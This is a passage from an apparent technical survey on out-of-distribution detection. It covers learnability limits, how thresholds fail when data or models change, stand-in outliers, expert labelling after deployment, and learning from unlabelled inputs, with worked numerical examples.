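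Suppose half of all inputs are unfamiliar, and familiar scores are spread evenly between 0 and 2. In one situation, all unfamiliar scores lie below 0, so a threshold of 0 makes no errors. In another, they are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best threshold is then 1, which rejects half of the familiar inputs and so has an error rate of 25%. An algorithm that sees only familiar data has to choose the same threshold in both situations, because the familiar data look the same. Choosing 0 gives an error rate of 50% in the second situation, while choosing 1 gives 25% in the first. A threshold of 0.5 has an error rate 12.5 percentage points higher than the best threshold in each situation, however much familiar data the algorithm has.

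Familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap in the second situation, but Fang and colleagues found that detection can remain unlearnable even without overlap. For detectors built from fully connected networks, ruling out overlap makes detection learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are 256³⁰⁷² possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, so the result offers little practical reassurance. In an extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), they proved similar limits for AUROC, so the problem affects ranking as well as the choice of threshold.

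In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) looked for extra assumptions that would make detection possible. One is a known minimum distance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. A detector that accepts only inputs within that distance of a training example never accepts an unfamiliar one, and its false alarms disappear as the training set grows, though nobody can say in advance how much data it will need. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties of this kind. Engineers who rely on such a property have to justify it for their application, since they can't confirm it from the familiar data.

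### When the data or the model change

The conformal guarantee also fails if familiar inputs change after calibration, because the old and new inputs are no longer exchangeable. Suppose the scores of familiar inputs follow a normal distribution and the threshold rejects the lowest 5%. If fog lowers every score by one standard deviation, the false-alarm rate rises to 26%. A change that raises the scores reduces false alarms, but if it also raises the scores of unfamiliar inputs, the threshold accepts more of those inputs.

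*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, gives three options when new inputs differ from the calibration data: collect calibration data under the new conditions, model the change, or accept that the guarantee no longer applies. One way to model the change is to reweight the calibration inputs. If 10% of the calibration images show night scenes but 50% of the new inputs do, each night image should count five times as much as before and each day image five-ninths as much. This works only if the calibration set contains some night images and the new night scenes look like the ones in that set.

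Fresh calibration data from a running system may contain unfamiliar inputs that nobody has noticed. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) reports that such contamination usually makes detectors reject too few inputs. For example, if the 20 lowest scores in a set of 1,000 belong to unfamiliar inputs, a threshold at the 50th-lowest score rejects only about 3% of familiar inputs instead of the intended 5%. This threshold is too low, so more unfamiliar inputs pass. The paper proposes having people label a small number of suspicious calibration inputs, such as 50, and removing the outliers they find.

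Changing the model or its list of classes also invalidates the old threshold. In the earlier example of MCM with 100 classes, a familiar image scored 0.0114 and an unfamiliar one 0.0109, so a threshold of 0.011 would separate them. Adding 100 more classes with the same low similarities would reduce the scores to about 0.0057 and 0.0055, and the same threshold would reject both images.

A new threshold restores the false-alarm rate, but the score may no longer suit the task. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) tested seven detectors for vision-language models on 17 familiar datasets. With CLIP, every detector had an FPR95 above 80% on at least one dataset. On ImageNet, FPR95 was 60.0% for MCM and 72.7% for MaxLogit, but on bird photographs it was about 23% for MCM and 2% for MaxLogit. The level of the logits, which MCM discards, separated the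 birds from other images almost perfectly. When they replaced CLIP with other vision-language models, the best of five simple scores changed in seven of 13 cases. They recommend retesting the detector whenever the familiar data or the model changes.

They also propose a score that depends less on which score one starts with. It converts the original score, the level of the logits and the lead of the top class into percentiles among familiar images, then uses the lowest of the three. They set the threshold using a separate set of familiar images. The method reduced MCM's average FPR95 from 42.6% to 30.5%, and the gap between the best and worst of five detectors from 29.9 points to 3.3.

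In reinforcement learning, where a system acts over many steps, *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) found that a detector could rank normal and abnormal steps well but still take too long to cross its alarm threshold.

### Stand-ins for unfamiliar inputs

Testing a threshold on artificial outliers before deployment can at least indicate that it accepts too much. Mondal and colleagues propose holding out some of the known classes to serve as these outliers. They compared this with two simpler methods, which use either images of random noise or familiar images altered to fool the classifier. The results of both simpler methods depended heavily on the strength of the noise or alteration, and neither was consistently better. Holding out classes worked better for detectors with many settings, but made little difference for those with few.

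Mondal and colleagues used held-out classes as stand-ins for unfamiliar inputs to tune detectors. These classes could also be used to estimate how many unfamiliar inputs a given threshold accepts, but the estimate would come from networks trained on fewer classes and would apply only to new classes that resemble the known ones.

### Asking people after deployment

Vishwakarma and colleagues limit the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted, not the false-alarm rate, by learning from people while the system is running. Their method works with any score:

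1. Start with a threshold so high that every input goes to an expert, who labels it familiar or unfamiliar.
2. Once the system begins to accept inputs, continue to send all rejected ones to the expert, along with a random 20% of accepted ones.
3. Estimate the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted, counting each one found in the random sample as five.
4. Use the lowest threshold for which this estimate, plus a margin for sampling error, is at most 5%.

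Suppose the expert finds 190 unfamiliar inputs among those rejected and two in the random sample. Those two represent about ten accepted inputs, so the system accepted an estimated 10 of 200 unfamiliar inputs, or 5%. Adding the margin would put this over the limit, so the system would need a higher threshold.

The main cost is the initial wait, during which people review everything. In simulations, it lasted as follows:

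| Share of inputs that are unfamiliar | Inputs before the first automatic answer | Unfamiliar inputs among them |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,770 | about 354 |
| 10% | 3,549 | about 355 |
| 5% | 7,054 | about 353 |
| 2.5% | 14,167 | about 354 |

The system needed about 354 unfamiliar inputs each time. If only 1% of inputs were unfamiliar, it would have to wait for about 35,000 inputs, so a company that received 10,000 would have to review them all. Vishwakarma and colleagues used a smaller margin in these tests than their proof requires, because the proven margin was too cautious to be practical. Using it would make the wait longer.

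This guarantee depends only on the scores of unfamiliar inputs, so changes in familiar inputs don't affect it. But it holds only while the unfamiliar inputs come from the same distribution. The method can adapt to new kinds by using only the most recent unfamiliar inputs. With a short window, it detects a change sooner but leaves a wider margin, so more familiar inputs go to the expert. After detecting a change, a cautious system can return to reviewing every input.

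In *ASAT* (2025), Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak also use the expert's labels to train a new score. This lets the system accept more of the familiar inputs under the same 5% limit. The proof covers a version that checks each new score only on labels collected after that score was trained. The system can still exceed the limit for a while after the unfamiliar inputs change.

### Learning from unlabelled inputs

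A running system collects far more inputs than people can label. *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* (2022) introduced WOODS, which trains a detector on an unlabelled mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The detector is trained to reject as much of the mixture as possible while keeping both false alarms on known familiar data and the classifier's errors below set limits. Since it must accept familiar inputs, it can reject more of the mixture mainly by learning to recognise the unfamiliar ones. On the same data, WOODS's FPR95 was 7.36 points lower than that of a method that treats every input in the mixture as unfamiliar.

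*How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2024) used the same design, in which unfamiliar inputs make up 10% of the mixture. The unfamiliar test images come from the same dataset as those in the mixture. Good results therefore show that a detector can learn to reject a kind of input it has already received, but not that it will reject a new kind. The mixture may also contain known classes in new conditions. When *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2023) included corrupted digits in the mixture, a version of WOODS classified 97.9% of ordinary digits correctly but only 88.1% of corrupted ones.

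Detectors that learn from their own decisions can also get steadily worse. Some keep a memory of inputs that seem unfamiliar and compare new inputs with it. Balachandran tested such a detector on streams where unfamiliar inputs were rare and arrived in bursts. Between bursts, the detector added the most unusual familiar inputs to its memory, which made similar ones look unfamiliar too. Familiar inputs ended up making up more than 90% of the memory, and AUROC fell by an average of 16.3 points compared with the same detector without updates. Admitting only inputs that passed a test against a fixed set of familiar data prevented the collapse, but the updates still didn't improve detection.

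Balachandran also proposes a way to reset the threshold without labels. If at most 5% of recent inputs are unfamiliar and the limit on false alarms is 10%, the system can reject the lowest-scoring 9.5% of all recent inputs, because even if every rejected input were familiar, they would make up no more than 10% of the familiar ones. The method estimates the share of unfamiliar inputs from the inputs themselves, with a safety margin. In all 1,695 tests with changed data, it kept false alarms within the limit, at an average of 4.2%. It typically caught about two thirds as many unfamiliar inputs as a threshold set with the correct labels.

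Part of that loss is unavoidable. Suppose 10% of familiar inputs used to look unusual, and 14.5% of recent inputs do. In the first case, all the recent inputs may be familiar and conditions may have changed. In the second, the familiar inputs may be the same as before and 5% of recent inputs may be unfamiliar, since 5% plus a tenth of the remaining 95% is also 14.5%. If the unfamiliar inputs look exactly like the unusual familiar ones, the unlabelled data are identical in both cases. To keep false alarms at 10% in the first case, the system can reject at most 10/14.5, or 69%, of the unusual inputs. Therefore, unless someone labels some of the inputs, no method can catch more than 69% of the unfamiliar ones in the second case.
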